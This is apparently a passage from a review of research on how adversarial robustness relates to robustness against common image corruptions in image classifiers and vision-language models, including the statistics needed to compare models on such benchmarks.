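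When a model answers in free text, the boundary between right and wrong answers depends on the scoring rule. A stricter judge or a longer list of accepted captions moves that boundary.

For a targeted attack, $p$ would have to be the rate at which noise produces the attacker's chosen answer. In one example from the paper, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" at $s=0.08$, which implies that the nearest such error is about 0.25 away. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, fairly close to the prediction. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label, "indri", at 0.024, about eight times closer. Corruption benchmarks usually publish only the overall error rate. Noise will also almost never make a model write an attacker's exact sentence, so nobody could estimate $p$ for that goal by sampling.

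Noise can still help expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that blocked gradient searches without removing the nearby errors, and none improved accuracy under noise. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, since Adversarial Logit Pairing helped with ordinary changes but still failed as a defence.

### What studies of image classifiers found

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tried to improve each kind of robustness separately and measured both. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, then trained further copies on either ten kinds of common perturbation or adversarial images. A model's score is its accuracy on altered images divided by its accuracy on clean ones.

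| Training | Ten kinds of damage, average | Noise | Blur | Contrast | Brightness | White-box gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| On ordinary damage | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| On gradient attacks | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

Training on damaged images did almost nothing to protect against attacks, and training on attacks left the average score on damaged images unchanged. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. The first result is clear for these networks. But the average in the second result stayed the same only because large effects cancelled out. Training on attacks helped with noise and blur but made the model worse on contrast, brightness and shifted images.

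The conclusion therefore depends on which corruptions are tested. Laugros and colleagues kept one kind of noise and one kind of blur because training on one kind of noise also helped with the others, and the same was true of blur. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur. Counting their noise score three times and their blur score four times gives an average of 0.83 for ordinary training and 0.88 for adversarial training, so adversarial training would seem to help the same networks. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) suggests choosing corruptions that overlap less, much as researchers already advise testing a defence with dissimilar attacks.

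Other teams disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with ordinary image corruption. Ford and colleagues found that it improved overall accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that it can strongly reduce robustness to corruption on ImageNet, especially to fog and low contrast.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced part of the disagreement to the size of the perturbations used in adversarial training. Earlier studies had mostly used public models without adjusting this size. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 74.5% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adversarial training with perturbations of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%, because the larger perturbations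 also reduced accuracy on clean images. The most attack-resistant model was therefore not the most accurate on corrupted images.

The gain nearly disappeared on larger photographs. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the best budget raised accuracy on damaged pictures only from 47.5% to 47.7%, or to 48.4% when the budget limited the total Euclidean change. Kireev and colleagues also found that a model trained only on noise of one strength had a higher loss on both weaker and stronger noise. Mixing clean pictures into training raised the model's accuracy across all kinds of damage from 80.5% to 85.0%.

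Since then, researchers have tested much larger classifiers and run adversarial training on far more data, but newer results for vision-language models still show a drawback. Adversarially fine-tuning CLIP into FARE made LLaVA's captions more sensitive to image damage, whereas adversarial training with a small perturbation budget had helped the CIFAR-10 classifiers cope with it.

### Comparing models and changing one

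*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that a correlation across models and the effect of changing a model can have opposite signs. The study covers 55 ImageNet classifiers, 19 of them adversarially trained. Across those 19, the published ImageNet-C scores and the accuracies under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, have a rank correlation of 0.98. A buyer choosing among the 19 could use ImageNet-C, which takes less compute, to find the models that best resist AutoAttack.

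Adversarial training tends to lower the damage score. Fourteen of the architectures have both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and the adversarially trained one did worse on ImageNet-C in 13 cases. The average loss was about 12 points on a scale where 100 means no errors. Not all of this loss is due to adversarial training, because some versions came from different teams with different training methods.

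Both patterns can hold because better architectures do better on everything. Among the 19 adversarially trained classifiers, clean accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.97 with accuracy under attack. After adjusting for clean accuracy, damage and attack scores still have a partial correlation of about 0.7, so the damage test may add some information, though this estimate depends on a few small differences in rank. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that clean accuracy also predicts accuracy on many kinds of unfamiliar pictures, though the correlation is weaker for some artificial corruptions.

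In this group, the attacker's knowledge mattered less than the size of the changes the attack could make. Liu and colleagues report that the classifiers that best resisted white-box attacks generally also resisted transfer attacks best. But a ResNet-152 trained against changes of up to 16/255 was less accurate than one trained at 4/255 when the attack used 4/255 (41.0% compared with 46.7%), and more accurate when the attack used 8/255.

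For vision-language models, the image encoder is an obvious common cause. Suppose a model's damage score is $e+u$ and its resistance to an attack is $e+v$. Here $e$ is the encoder's contribution, $u$ covers whatever affects only the damage score, and $v$ covers whatever affects only the attack score, such as the way the model words its answers. If the three vary independently, the correlation across models is

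$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_e^2+\sigma_u^2)(\sigma_e^2+\sigma_v^2)}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one part. With variances of 1 for $e$ and 0.25 for the other two, the correlation is 0.8. A developer who trains the language model to make better guesses from blurred pictures would raise $u$ and the damage score, but would gain nothing against the attack.

Two scores can also correlate weakly even when both depend on the encoder. With variances of 1 for $e$, 1 for $u$ and 9 for $v$, the correlation is only 0.22, although a better encoder would raise both scores equally. This could be true of the scores in B-AVIBench, because its models differ in their language models, connecting layers and answer styles as well as their encoders. Changing only the encoder and running both tests again, as the LLaVA experiments did, would show whether it is.

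### Larger collections of models

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested 6,466 small networks that differed only in architecture and were all trained the same way, without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the networks' robustness rankings agreed more closely between different budgets of one attack than between different attacks. Rankings under different kinds of ordinary image corruption were mostly uncorrelated, so even corruption robustness did not behave like a single quality.

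Jung and colleagues also tried to predict the rankings without running attacks, using how sharply a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. This worked well for small budgets and poorly for large ones, as one would expect if decision boundaries are nearly flat close to a picture but curve farther away.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 image classifiers on 106 tests from Brain-Score, a library that measures how closely models resemble human and animal vision and how well they handle distorted pictures. Average scores on the engineering tests, which include the distortions, explained at most 27% of the variation in accuracy under AutoAttack, a correlation of about 0.52. Average scores for similarity to brain recordings and to human behaviour explained at most 13% and 7% respectively.

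Some individual tests predicted resistance much better than the averages did, particularly tests of whether a model relies on texture or shape, so averaging can discard useful information. But with 106 tests, assuming they were independent, the strongest correlation would probably be about 0.25 in absolute value even if none had any real link to resistance. The best predictors therefore need checking on models that were not used to select them.

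### How many models a correlation needs

Most studies of vision-language models are too small to show whether a moderate link exists. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $\rho$, the approximate number of models needed is

$$n=3+\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho}\right)^2$$

By this calculation, a study needs 85 models to detect a correlation of 0.3, 29 for 0.5 and 14 for 0.7. Rank correlations need slightly more. With B-AVIBench's 14 models, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more than half the time.

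The formula assumes that the models are independent, but models from one company or family rarely are. The correlation of 0.97 between MPCAttack and IAU-FOA is based on five GPT, three Claude and three Gemini models. If the scores of two models from the same company correlate at 0.8 on each test, these 11 models provide roughly as much information about the correlation between the two tests as four independent ones.

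Desai and colleagues, whose 53 language models belong to 31 families, dealt with this problem by repeatedly resampling whole families at random and recalculating the correlations each time to see how much they varied. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HELM Safety, also takes each model's developer into account when it tests what the benchmark measures.

Narrow ranges of scores also weaken correlations. If the full population of models has a correlation of $\rho$, and the tested models have only a fraction $k$ of its spread on the predicting test, the expected correlation under a linear relationship falls to

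$$\rho'=\frac{k\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+k^2\rho^2}}$$

With half the spread, a correlation of 0.7 becomes 0.44, and the number of models needed to detect it rises from 14 to 39.

VLM-RobustBench shows how a hard test can push models' scores close together. Saxena and colleagues report mean corruption errors for each category of damage, which range from 56 to about 101 on MMBench but all fall between 85 and 102 on MMMU-Pro. Small measurement errors can therefore change the models' ranking more easily on MMMU-Pro. A strong attack can have the same effect by reducing every ordinary model's accuracy to nearly zero. Hoak and colleagues kept the scores far enough apart to compare by using budgets of 1/255 or less. Their results are therefore weak evidence of which models would withstand the more usual 4/255 or 8/255.

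Measuring the effect of a change takes fewer models, because each model is compared with itself. In Liu and colleagues' results, 13 of 14 architectures had a lower ImageNet-C score after adversarial training. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 550.
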